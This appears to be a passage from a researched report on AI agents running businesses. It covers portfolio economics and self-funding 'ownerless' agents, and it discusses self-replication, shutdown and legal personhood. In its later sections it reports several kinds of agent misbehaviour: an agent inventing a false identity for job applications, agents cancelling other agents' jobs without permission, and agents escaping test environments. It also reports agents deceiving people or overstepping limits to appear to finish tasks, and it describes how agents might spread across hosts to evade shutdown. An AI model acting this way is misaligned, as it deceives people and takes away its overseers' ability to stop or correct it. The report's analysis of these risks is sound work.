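The table leaves out Skyfall's third business, which Steve had been running for only a week.

| Case | Who chose the idea | Who funded it | Human steps | Revenue | Costs disclosed | Who reported it |
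|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polsia's 7,437 active businesses | Owners, or Polsia on request | Owners | Direction and corrections | $4 or $20 a month on average | Fees, advertising and AI costs, for all businesses together | Anonymous critic, using Polsia's API |
| NanoCorp's most successful user | The user | The user | Not disclosed | Just over $1,200 in total | None | NanoCorp's founder |
| Skyfall's first business | Previous owner | Skyfall | Goals, major approvals, legal work and taxes | Up 127.7%; amount not disclosed | None | Skyfall |
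| Skyfall's second business | Previous owner | Skyfall | The same | 3% below purchase level; amount not disclosed | None | Skyfall |
| StyleFits | The agent | Listen Labs | Entering keys, passing identity checks | $1,293 | $2,000 for advertising; other costs only partly | Listen Labs |
| nanobot | The agent | Presumably its owner | A person was involved | $0 after two days | None among its results | The agent |

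Nearly everyone who reported these results had something to gain from them. Polsia, NanoCorp, Skyfall and Listen Labs all had products to promote, and the anonymous critic wanted Polsia to look bad. The critic's figures are still the most useful in the table because they cover thousands of businesses, including those that earned nothing. NanoCorp's founder described only its most successful business.

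The two largest totals for individual new businesses are very similar. StyleFits lost money, while NanoCorp's top user may have made a profit. An operator would need to know how much that user spent and how many hours they worked before trying to repeat the result.

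## The economics of launching many small products

Few AI-run businesses have earned much, but if each launch is cheap enough, a small number of successes among a thousand products can pay for all the failures. Competition makes this harder, because everyone else can launch products cheaply too.

### What a launch has to earn back

The expected profit from one launch is:

p × m / c − K

Here p is the chance that the product finds paying customers, m is its monthly margin if it does (subscription income minus running costs), c is its monthly churn, and K is the launch cost. Dividing m by c gives the margin over the product's whole life. At 8% churn, a product that earns $100 in its first month and wins no new customers earns $92 in its second and $84.64 in its third, for a lifetime total of $1,250.

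The portfolio covers its costs when p, the share of launches that find paying customers, equals the break-even success rate of K × c / m.

Suppose a launch costs $190.59, made up of $10.59 for a domain, $50 for model use, $30 for six months' hosting and $100 for marketing. The table shows how the break-even rate changes with the other numbers.

| Case | K | m | c | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
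| Starting example | $190.59 | $100 | 8% | 15.2% |
| Marketing cut to $20 | $110.59 | $100 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Margin of $30 | $190.59 | $30 | 8% | 50.8% |
| Churn of 17% | $190.59 | $100 | 17% | 32.4% |
| Margin of $30 and churn of 17% | $190.59 | $30 | 17% | 108% |

In the last row, the operator loses money even if every launch succeeds. A product that earns a few dollars a month is hardly worth launching at any realistic success rate, no matter how cheaply an agent can build it.

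A .com domain now costs at least $11.17, which raises the starting result only from 15.2% to 15.3%. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026) tested AI models on building 29 multi-screen mobile apps, and the average cost per app ranged from $0.15 to $2.90, depending on the model. A $50 budget would therefore pay for a first version and leave most of the money for repairs and upkeep.

The $100 marketing figure is much less certain. Claude Fable 5.2 spent $156 per sale when it ran five real businesses, and at that rate $100 would not bring in one customer. That budget might be enough to test whether anyone clicks on an advertisement, but if a product had ten subscribers, nearly all of them would have to come from other sources.

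The 17% monthly churn in the table comes from mobile apps. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026), which covers more than 115,000 apps, found that about 11% of subscribers on monthly plans were still paying after a year at the median low-priced app, and 6% at the median high-priced app. That is equivalent to losing a steady 17% and 21% of subscribers a month, respectively. Companies may keep a work tool longer than people keep a phone app subscription, so 8% monthly churn is possible for micro-SaaS, but it is not a safe assumption.

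### How revenue is spread among small products

The best figures on what small products earn come from two sets of products that already take payments. The forum post *I analyzed 5,079 Stripe-verified startups* (2026) summarises projects on TrustMRR, a site where founders publish revenue verified by Stripe. These projects are closer to micro-SaaS than the mobile apps covered by RevenueCat, a billing software provider that reports what apps earn a year after launch.

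| Monthly revenue | TrustMRR projects | RevenueCat apps after one year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter earn less than | Not reported | $16 |
| Half earn less than | $169 | $72 |
| The top quarter earn more than | About $800 | $429 |
| The top tenth earn more than | $10,000 | $2,574 |
| The top hundredth earn more than | $98,500 | Not reported |

RevenueCat calls $72 the average, but it must be the median, because the top tenth alone would raise the mean to at least $257. Someone with one product will probably earn close to the median, while an operator with a thousand earns closer to the mean per product. The figures in the table imply a mean of at least $2,000 a month on TrustMRR and $340 among RevenueCat's apps.

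Those means make a portfolio look very attractive because, with the costs and churn of the starting example, it breaks even if the average launch, counting failures, earns a margin of $15.25 a month. But founders choose whether to list a project on TrustMRR, and few would list one that earns nothing. RevenueCat's data also leave out apps whose developers never got as far as installing its software. The developers in both datasets also probably put far more than $191 into each product, counting the value of their own time.

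Polsia's customers are a closer comparison. Their active businesses averaged either $4 or $20 a month in revenue, one below and one above the $15.25 line. Even $20 may not be enough to support a fleet, because it is revenue rather than margin and excludes some 111,000 inactive companies. The owners were also spending about $22 a month per active business on advertising, which would use up the example's $100 marketing budget in less than five months.

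RevenueCat also reports that 17% of new apps reach $1,000 in monthly revenue within two years. Suppose an operator counts only these apps as successes, pays an app store 30% of revenue, and loses 17% of subscribers each month. The operator would break even if 4.6% of launches succeeded. That is just over a quarter of RevenueCat's rate, so an operator could succeed much less often than ordinary developers and still make money. However, those developers had two years to reach $1,000, and an operator who stopped paying for hosting after six months would shut down some apps that would have reached it later.

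Older products on TrustMRR earn much more, with a median of $148 a month in their first year and $2,509 five years later. Much of the difference is probably due to weak products disappearing, so it is not evidence that a typical product will grow seventeenfold if its owner waits.

Revenue also depends on the type of customer. A year after launch, the top quarter of business apps earned more than $4,554 a month, compared with more than $552 for the top quarter of games, according to PPC Land (2026). *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) covers solo founders who used Stripe Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up a company. After two years, the median founder selling to businesses had more than four times the revenue of the median founder selling to consumers. An operator could tell its agents to look for business customers, but its rivals could do the same.

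### Cheap launches attract rivals

If 20% of a fleet's launches succeed, the fleet makes an average profit of $59.41 per launch at the starting example's costs. Other operators can rent the same models and copy the method, which economists call free entry. As they do, more products compete for the same customers and the success rate falls. Operators have a reason to keep entering until the success rate reaches 15.2%, where the expected profit is zero.

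Cheaper launches restore the profit only temporarily. Suppose customers will support 1,000 new successful products a month, each worth $1,250 over its life. At $190.59 per launch, operators can make about 6,560 launches before their spending equals the $1.25 million those successes are worth. If the cost falls to $50, they can make 25,000 launches before they reach the same limit. At that point the success rate has dropped from 15.2% to 4%, and operators again make no profit.

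Launches are increasing. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that developers published 235,800 new apps in Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) examined 160,000 Product Hunt launches in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. Annual launches on the site rose by 40% from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and people working alone accounted for a disproportionate share of the growth.

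New products now succeed somewhat less often. RevenueCat's figure fell from 19% to 17% in a year. Among the solo founders in Carey's data, median revenue in the first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue for the top tenth rose 19%. Top-tenth founders earned 61 times as much as the median founder, up from 34 times four years earlier. These changes fit the theory, but they could also mean that cheap tools have drawn in less committed founders whose products would have struggled in any market.

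Kim and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Much of the growth on Product Hunt came from products that their makers launched once and did not update within a year, while teams took a growing share of the highest ranks. A fleet that launches a product, waits and closes it would closely resemble the solo founders, so teams' success rates may not apply to its launches.

Free entry removes the profit of operators who have no advantage over new entrants. An operator who can acquire customers for less, has better ideas or holds data that nobody else has can still make money. Cheap coding alone is a poor advantage because everyone with access to the same models has it.

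### Are the extra products wasted?

Operators can fail to profit without leaving customers worse off. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows when free entry leads to too many firms. In its model, each firm pays a set-up cost to enter a market and then competes. A new firm gains from every customer it wins, including those it takes from rivals (which Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing), but society gains little when a customer switches between similar products.

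Their main result applies when all products are identical, each firm sells less as more firms enter, and prices stay above the cost of supplying one more unit. Free entry then tends to produce more firms than would be best for society, and never falls short of the best number by more than one firm. In a standard case where firms choose how much to sell, the number that enter (N) and the best number (B) satisfy (N + 1)² = (B + 1)³, so seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best.

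The harm can be small even when too many firms enter a market. In that example, free entry wastes 7.8% of the possible gains from the market when three firms would be best, and 3.8% when eight would be. The waste approaches zero as set-up costs do, provided competition pushes prices down towards costs. A thousand surplus invoicing tools that cost $50 each would waste $50,000, which is small compared with what freelancers spend on invoicing.

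Variety can reverse the result. When a new product differs from the existing ones, some customers value it at more than its price. The seller does not collect that extra value, so it may stay out of the market even though customers would benefit from its product. Mankiw and Whinston show that either effect can be larger. A fleet adds variety when it builds a tool for a trade nobody has served, but another general invoicing tool mostly takes customers from existing ones.

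There is little sign so far in app stores that the new products give people much that they want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed each month's new apps for three months. Launches on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings for each month's new apps did not increase. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people can't find them.

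They also argue that the figures rule out a benefit from people finding apps that suit them better, which slightly overstates the evidence. If the number of launches doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still reach ten ratings. Some customers could be better off even though the typical launch is less successful.

### Customers who build the tool themselves

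A fleet's potential customers can also use agents to build their own software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) sets out the costs a customer would compare. The costs of buying are the subscription, integration, administration and any lock-in to the seller. The costs of building are the first version, checking, data migration, hosting, maintenance and expected failures.

Suppose a freelancer pays $10 a month for an invoicing tool, or $240 over two years. An agent builds a replacement for $3, and the freelancer, whose time is worth $50 an hour, spends an hour explaining and checking it. If the tool needs ten minutes of attention a month, the two-year total is $253 before hosting, so the subscription is slightly cheaper. If it needs only five minutes, the total is $153. A seller can spread the same maintenance over all its customers, but this advantage shrinks as agents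 get better at maintenance.

Some organisations already choose to build software with coding agents instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build it with coding agents. The survey did not measure whether those tools worked or how much the organisations would have spent. In a separate survey of developers, 18.6% of those who built software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors.

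Spending data suggest the opposite. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the second figure measures what firms pay their developers, so it would miss the extra output of a developer who used an agent to build twice as much for the same salary.

Malo and colleagues expect customers to replace narrow, self-contained tools first, and most micro-SaaS products fit that description. They also found up to 575 open-source projects that might replace one of 12 well-known commercial products, and a third of those projects were created since February 2025. Even a customer who never builds anything could mention these options when asking for a discount. In the profit formula, this competition lowers p and m and raises c.

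### Why a thousand bets can behave like ten

Launching many products reduces risk only if they fail for different reasons. If each of a fleet's 1,000 launches has an independent 20% chance of success, the fleet's success rate will typically differ from 20% by about 1.3 percentage points, so it is almost certain to exceed the 15.2% needed to break even.

A fleet's launches are not independent, because one event can affect hundreds of them. Google might change how it ranks new sites, a payment company might freeze a shared account, or an agent might install a bad update on every product. The model that chose the products might also make the same error about customers each time.

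Correlation measures how strongly two outcomes move together, from 0 for independent outcomes to 1 for outcomes that always match. If every pair of n launches has a correlation of r, the portfolio spreads risk only as well as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent launches would. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 launches spread risk about as well as 10 independent ones. Launching 10,000 products would barely reduce the risk further, because the equivalent number of independent launches can't exceed 1 / r, which is 10 in this case.

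| Correlation between launches | Equivalent independent bets | Typical error in a 20% success rate | Chance that 1,000 launches lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 4.2 points | About 1 in 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.7 points | About 2 in 5 |

For the correlated fleets, the last column assumes that the underlying success rate follows a beta distribution, a common choice for a quantity between 0 and 1. The correlations are also assumptions, but even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in a fleet's results, makes an otherwise nearly guaranteed profit far from certain.

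Correlation does not change the average profit, so an operator with plenty of money could accept the risk. At a correlation of 0.1, the typical error of 12.7 points equals about $159,000 on a portfolio that cost $190,590 to launch. A small operator might run out of money before its luck improved. Testing 50 launches before paying for the other 950 would limit the loss, although a good result from the first 50 could be due to conditions that later change.

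### How similar are different models' ideas?

Asking several models for ideas may not be enough to diversify an operator's products. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models, so different companies' models often gave nearly the same answer.

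*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier work compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests. Two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. The earlier work also had no human answers for comparison. It reported that the models' metaphors about time formed just two main clusters, but the 2026 paper found more than two clusters for each of the 12 topics it tested.

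*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people and language models in five datasets and found that the models' ideas were significantly less varied overall. Some of the data came from models as old as GPT-3, so today's gap could be larger or smaller. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that several models' ideas remained similar even when researchers prompted them to be more creative, and that the ideas leaned heavily towards digital technology. That bias would matter little to a software company, but agents' habit of selling guides to AI would be a bigger problem.

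People who use AI may not have the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that solo founders launched products with more unusual combinations of features after ChatGPT appeared. A person may bring an idea from their own job and need the model only to build it.

Products with similar descriptions may not succeed or fail together. Two nearly identical invoicing tools could get very different amounts of search traffic. But if they attract the same customers, the operator's average profit also falls, because the two tools split sales that one could have made.

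Giving agents different starting points may help them divide up work. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options and could complete at most eight jobs. Groups using OpenAI's Sol model completed an average of 6.0 jobs. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised that to 7.25, while giving all of them the same number lowered it to 5.12. Google's Gemini also did best with different numbers, but Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice every time.

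A fleet's operator could assign each agent a different trade, country or set of customer interviews, which would give the agent more information than a number would. The operator would still need to check that the products differ, since agents can turn many different complaints into the same app.

### When fleets compete with each other

Rival fleets using similar models and the same public data may also all rush into the same markets, or all avoid them. In an experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose routes after receiving the same warning. The people spread out, but the agents kept avoiding one road even when it was less crowded. Of the 240 people, 129 had average journeys of less than an hour, but none of the agents did. If a popular report said invoicing software was overcrowded, fleets could similarly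 abandon a market that had room for them.

Fleets would also compete for shared resources, such as places on a launch site or the patience of people who receive cold email. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that serve different people but draw on one limited resource. It compared a single coordinator acting for everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in three of those settings, with teams whose agents could communicate.

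| Shared resource | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of added code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

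In the fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and the coordinator met a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Teams of separate agents failed in several ways. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission. When arranging meals and trips, an agent often completed the order before reading another agent's message.

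Most of these failures had a remedy, but it differed by setting. Teams of four and eight shared the budget better than the coordinator did once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, but this did not work for the largest teams. For meals and trips, a lead agent made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues instead blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

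A single operator can apply such rules to its own fleet by having one agent divide the advertising budget or stop two products from emailing the same person. A business platform could do the same for its customers' agents. No one has that authority over competing operators, so they are more likely to exhaust a shared channel. The study does not show how hundreds of agents would behave, and its participants could all benefit from a compromise, which rival sellers cannot always do.

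If agents coordinated on prices, sellers would benefit at customers' expense. Agents in the vending-machine simulations agreed on prices by email, but agents may not need to communicate to coordinate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs in a simulated market could settle on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Fleets that give the same model the same pricing instructions might also arrive at similar prices.

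Higher prices would not necessarily make those fleets profitable. Mankiw and Whinston considered firms that behave as a cartel but can't keep new members out. High prices attract new firms until set-up costs use up the whole cartel profit. In their example, this wastes half of the possible gains from the market even when each firm's set-up cost is tiny. Operators in this position would charge customers cartel prices but spend the proceeds on launching more products.

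### Who profits if the launchers don't

An operator that makes 1,000 launches at $190.59 each pays about $100,000 to advertising companies, $50,000 to a model company, $30,000 to a hosting company and $10,590 for domains. These suppliers get paid whether or not any product gets a customer, as do business platforms that charge a monthly fee.

Some suppliers can keep more of this money than others. Cloudflare sells domains at cost, and many companies compete to provide hosting. Companies that control access to customers are much harder to avoid. Cheaper launches tend to push up advertising bids, so much of the benefit may go to Google and Meta.

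App stores take a share of sales, so they collect only from products that sell. Apple kept an estimated $34.21 billion of the $114.02 billion people spent on in-app purchases in 2025, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). A payment processor would typically take 59 cents of a $10 subscription to a web product.

Established products have also kept most of the market. Monthly launches of subscription apps rose from about 2,000 in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026, but apps launched before 2020 still earned 69% of all subscription revenue, according to Subscription Insider's *RevenueCat Data Shows Subscription App Growth Concentrating at the Top*. The owners of these older apps can use the same AI agents to reduce their costs.

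Customers gain if competition lowers prices or produces a tool that suits them better. If they build their own tools instead, the operator earns nothing from them, but the model company and the hosting company still get paid.

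## Agents that pay their own way without an owner

Since February 2026, anyone has been able to download software that lets an AI agent hold money, rent a server and register a domain. The agents whose accounts are public have earned almost nothing, and people have usually paid the agents' bills. The agents also depend on companies that can switch them off. No agent can legally own money, although one legal scholar argues that an agent could run a company with no human members.

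### How Automaton works

Automaton, Conway Research's open-source program, creates a wallet on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum when a person first runs it. The agent signs in to Conway's services with that wallet, so it needs no email address or payment card. The person names the agent and writes its first instructions. The agent then works in a loop of planning, acting and checking the results.

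The agent pays Conway Cloud to rent servers, register domains and use models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A scheduled program checks its balance even while the agent is idle. As the money runs down, the agent switches to a cheaper model, works less often and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

An agent with money to spare can copy itself by renting another server, putting money in a new wallet and writing the copy's instructions. Agents can also edit their own code, so later copies may differ from the first. Conway Research expects the agents that earn the most to survive and multiply.

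Every agent starts with three rules: it must do no harm, earn its living honestly and not deceive people. The first rule takes priority over the agent's survival. The agent can't edit these rules, but the code is public, so a person could remove them before starting an agent.

Most of these agents are only loosely "ownerless". The creator writes the instructions, can add money with one command and may audit every change the agent makes, so a court would probably treat that person as the operator. A truly ownerless agent might arise by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep running after their owners die. The money would normally pass to the owner's heirs, but they might be unable to reach it if only the agent had the wallet's keys.

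### Paying and being paid in stablecoins

Automaton pays through x402, a protocol named after the web's little-used "402 Payment Required" message. When an agent requests a paid service, such as a web search, the seller's server replies with a price and payment details. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server confirms the payment and then delivers the result. Neither side needs a card or an account with the other.

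The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value. USDC, for example, is meant to stay worth one dollar. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that introduced x402, lets agents pay in USDC without holding a second currency for network fees.

x402 is better suited to small purchases than to subscriptions. Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* describes a product that lets websites charge through x402, with examples such as a few cents for a web search or $0.99 for a resolved support request. A micro-SaaS product normally needs customers who pay by card every month, and a card processor's KYC checks require a person. An ownerless agent could ask for stablecoins instead, but few freelancers would open a cryptocurrency wallet to buy a $10 invoicing tool. It would be easier for the agent to sell data or small services to other agents.

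That market was tiny in August 2026. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a Manifund funding request from a man in Poland who runs such an agent, includes his full count of the x402 registry, which had 15,155 listings and about $32,000 of sales in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68% of those sales. The other listings together took in about $10,000, enough to pay for roughly 34 servers like the one his agent uses, and the median listing earned two cents a month. Ten days later the registry had shrunk to 14,441 listings.

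Services outside the registry may have earned more, and the man was asking for $8,000 to continue his counts, but his result agrees with a broader criticism by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026). In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, they argue that cryptocurrency payments by agents are promising because of their low fees, but that developers have shown only that such payments work and still need to measure their advantages over ordinary payment systems.

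### The survival condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider an agent self-funding when its expected income over some period at least equals its costs:

income ≥ model use + tools + hosting + payment fees + failed attempts

An agent selling software must also earn enough to renew its domains. Unlike the profit formula for a fleet, this condition includes no return to an owner, so an agent that exactly breaks even can continue indefinitely.

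The LessWrong essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* illustrates the idea with an invented agent that has $50 and takes freelance programming jobs. It earns $40 for building a web page and spends $30 on model use, leaving a profit of $10. The agent copies itself once it has more than $150 and gives each copy $50 and the lessons it has learned.

The $10 profit depends on the agent almost always succeeding. If a failed job also costs $30 and pays nothing, the agent needs to complete 75% of its jobs to break even. If the freelance site takes 10% of each payment, it needs to complete 83%. A server at $10 a day would use up the profit from one successful job every day.

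Breaking even on average is also not enough for an agent with little money. If the agent in the story fails its first job, it has $20 left, too little to attempt another. With a 90% success rate and no site fee, it would make an average profit of $6 per job, but one in ten such agents would still stop after the first job. An agent starting with $500 could fail 16 times in a row and still have money left. A lone agent has only its own balance, while an operator with a fleet can use one product's income to keep another going.

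How long the money lasts depends mostly on how much the agent uses its model. Claude Fable 5 spent about $16 a month on model fees in its best run of the simulated software company. Adding $5 for hosting and about $1 for a domain brings the total to $22 a month, which three customers paying $10 a month each would cover. At that rate, $600 would last 27 months. But an agent that spends $30 a day would use up the $600 in 20 days and would need about 90 such customers to break even. The simulation did not require the agent to write code or email real customers, so a working business would probably spend more than $22 a month.

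### What these agents have earned

There seems to be no reliable count of how many agents have covered their costs without gifts or token sales. Three accounts give both spending and income.

| Agent | Period | Spent | Earned | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund applicant's agent | One month | About $300 for a server | $1.11 | 0.4% |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 | 2.1% |
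| Agent described by vmxd | 14 days | $39.26 on model use | $0 | 0% |

The first agent started with $21.50 in its wallet and ended the month with $22.61. The balance rose only because its owner paid for the server himself. The agent never sold anything, and all its income came from bounties, which are paid tasks open to anyone. It did these tasks well. None of its 50 entries was rejected, and two came first, one of them against 128 people.

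The second account, samiopenlife's *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, comes from an agent with a budget of $30 a day. The agent reports that all five of its ways of earning money failed within 40 days, and that it spent much of the remaining time writing articles.

It may be Sami, the agent in Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*. That post describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money, and Sami survived. If the two are the same agent, it must have received at least $1,720 more, because its initial $600 and $50 of earnings would not cover $2,370 of spending, and calling it "self-employed" would be misleading.

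The third agent ran on software whose description closely matches Automaton's. It completed 276 goals in two weeks at only 14 cents each but earned nothing, vmxd reports in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. Many of the goals were to write sales proposals or compile lists of prospects, though the agent had no customers. It seems to have treated finishing a document as progress towards a sale.

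Other projects report how many agents have stopped. The maker of a service on Product Hunt said that 13 of its 23 agents were "dead", including one that spent $11 a day and lasted less than a week. One of the ten still running built 35 browser games to try to earn money. These ten may still be running only because they haven't spent their budgets yet. Build or Die (2026) has a similar log, which includes an agent that ran 950 times to try to sell a service and got no callers.

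Registrations are an even weaker measure than survival. *The AI agency gap*, an article written by the agent 0coCeo, cites another person's count, in which only three of the 24,570 agents registered under an Ethereum identity standard were live. Automaton uses the same standard.

Agents have received their largest sums from gifts and speculation. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. It later became a millionaire on paper through a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted. Spore.fun, launched the same year, runs agents that issue their own tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents rely on token sales alone, which leaves them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules. People who buy these tokens usually hope the price will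 rise, so the sales are weak evidence that an agent can make something customers want.

The threat of running out of money may not make an agent better at earning it either. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two simulated runs in which an AI model played the part of the internet. Both agents were told to make money "by any means necessary", and neither made any. The agent with 10,000 tokens remaining repeatedly reminded itself to stay lawful, while the agent with a million tokens invented a name, address and work history for job applications. Both suspected they were in a simulation, and one run at each budget isn't enough to show that the larger budget caused the dishonesty.

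### Who can switch the agent off

Conway Cloud can stop any agent that depends on it. The anonymous OKX post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* explains that the agent's code is open but the services that keep it running are not. Conway's private servers run the agent's virtual computer, process its payments and forward its requests to the model companies. Those companies could also cut Conway off, which might stop thousands of agents at once.

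When Automaton's creator announced it, Vitalik Buterin objected that an agent with a wallet still relies on centralised companies for its intelligence, EtherWorld reports. He was also concerned about "feedback distance", the time and number of steps between an AI's decision and a human's chance to correct it. A longer distance gives an agent more time to pursue the wrong goal before anyone notices.

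An agent gains no protection from copying itself if every copy uses the same host. Qu and colleagues argue that a group of agents becomes hard to remove only when its members can move between hosts and start new copies faster than others shut them down. An agent could get closer to this by downloading an open model and running it on computers rented from several companies. Some hosting and model services already accept cryptocurrency.

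An agent can also generate its wallet keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip, so that nobody else can read them. This prevents the creator from taking the agent's money, but whoever runs the machine can still turn it off. Spore.fun's agents use this technology.

An agent that kept its savings in USDC could also lose access to them without warning. Nobody can disable a wallet on Ethereum itself, but Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze the USDC held at a particular address. The agent could hold ether or bitcoin instead, but a fall in the price might leave it unable to pay for its server.

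### Could agents spread on their own?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created RepliBench to track the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. The tests cover getting money, computing power and a model's files, copying the model to a new computer, and staying there. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

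The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled more with copying themselves and staying in place. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would need to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. The tests are simplified, which may be why models could obtain money in them while agents with real wallets earned little. The results are more than a year old, and today's models are much more capable.

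In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud. It also found no decisive barrier to agents spreading on a large scale.

The figure shows how much money would be available to agents willing to commit crimes, but the 5% is an assumption. Agents would have to compete with human criminals using the same models, and banks and email companies would respond. The figure is also almost no use for estimating income from honest work, where an agent has to persuade someone to buy.

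Since then, agents have become much better at long tasks, and ordinary services now let them buy domains and servers. In 2026, OpenAI agents also escaped from test environments onto the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, they did not copy themselves or try to obtain other computers to run on, so OpenAI could still have turned them off.

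METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. For now, self-funding agents seem more likely to come from people deliberately starting agents like Automaton than from models escaping on their own.

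### Can a company have no human members?

An agent cannot own property, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that US company law might give software many of the practical benefits of legal personhood. A person would set up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member. The company's operating agreement, the contract that governs it, would require it to follow a program's decisions. The person would then leave the company, which would have no members but could still own a domain, sign contracts and go to court.

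Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. He also suggested avoiding the problem by making two companies members of each other before the last person leaves.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that such companies were possible but considered them dangerous, because criminals could use them and would be hard to hold responsible. LoPucki doubted that states would prevent this, since they compete for the fees that companies pay to register. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed with Bayern's reading of the law. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Scherer argued that legislators never meant LLC laws to let software control a company with no people in it, and that courts should not interpret them that way.

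No court appears to have settled the question. Even if Bayern is right, the company would struggle to pass KYC checks with no person in control of it. It could hold cryptocurrency without passing them, but a micro-SaaS business would still have to find customers willing to pay in stablecoins.

Several US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person would be the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would come closer to preventing it, because it would also ban AI systems from owning property and from serving as company managers.

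The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons". By 2020 it had changed course and said that AI systems had no legal personality.

The practical argument for giving agents some legal status is that a victim needs someone to sue. Qu and colleagues describe a limited status under which an agent could be fined or sued and would have to carry insurance. They worry that people would use full personhood to avoid responsibility for harm, so they would also hold liable anyone who materially helps to deploy an agent or benefits from its deployment. Courts would also need a way to seize the agent's funds.

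Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents because it would push those that could work lawfully into crime. It proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, linked to a responsible person where there is one. Authorities could then freeze the funds of ownerless agents that break the law and let the others trade. Building this system would be difficult, and the agents most likely to cause harm would have the strongest reason to avoid it.

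### Would owned agents drive them out?

The LessWrong post *The Agentic Clusterfuck* describes what might happen if an openly available agent could pay for its own computing and make a small profit. People would start huge numbers of them, and some would turn to scams or extortion. The agents best at making money and copying themselves would multiply, whether or not they treated people well. The author estimates a 35% chance that something roughly like this will happen within a few years.

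According to one reply to the post, such agents would lose to agents owned by companies. A large company pays less for computing, storage and electricity, and already has customers. If an owned agent can do the $40 job for $25 of model use, competition might push the price down to $27. An ownerless agent that spends $30 would then lose $3 on every job. The reply also extends this argument to crime, since gangs and hostile governments could run their own agents more cheaply.

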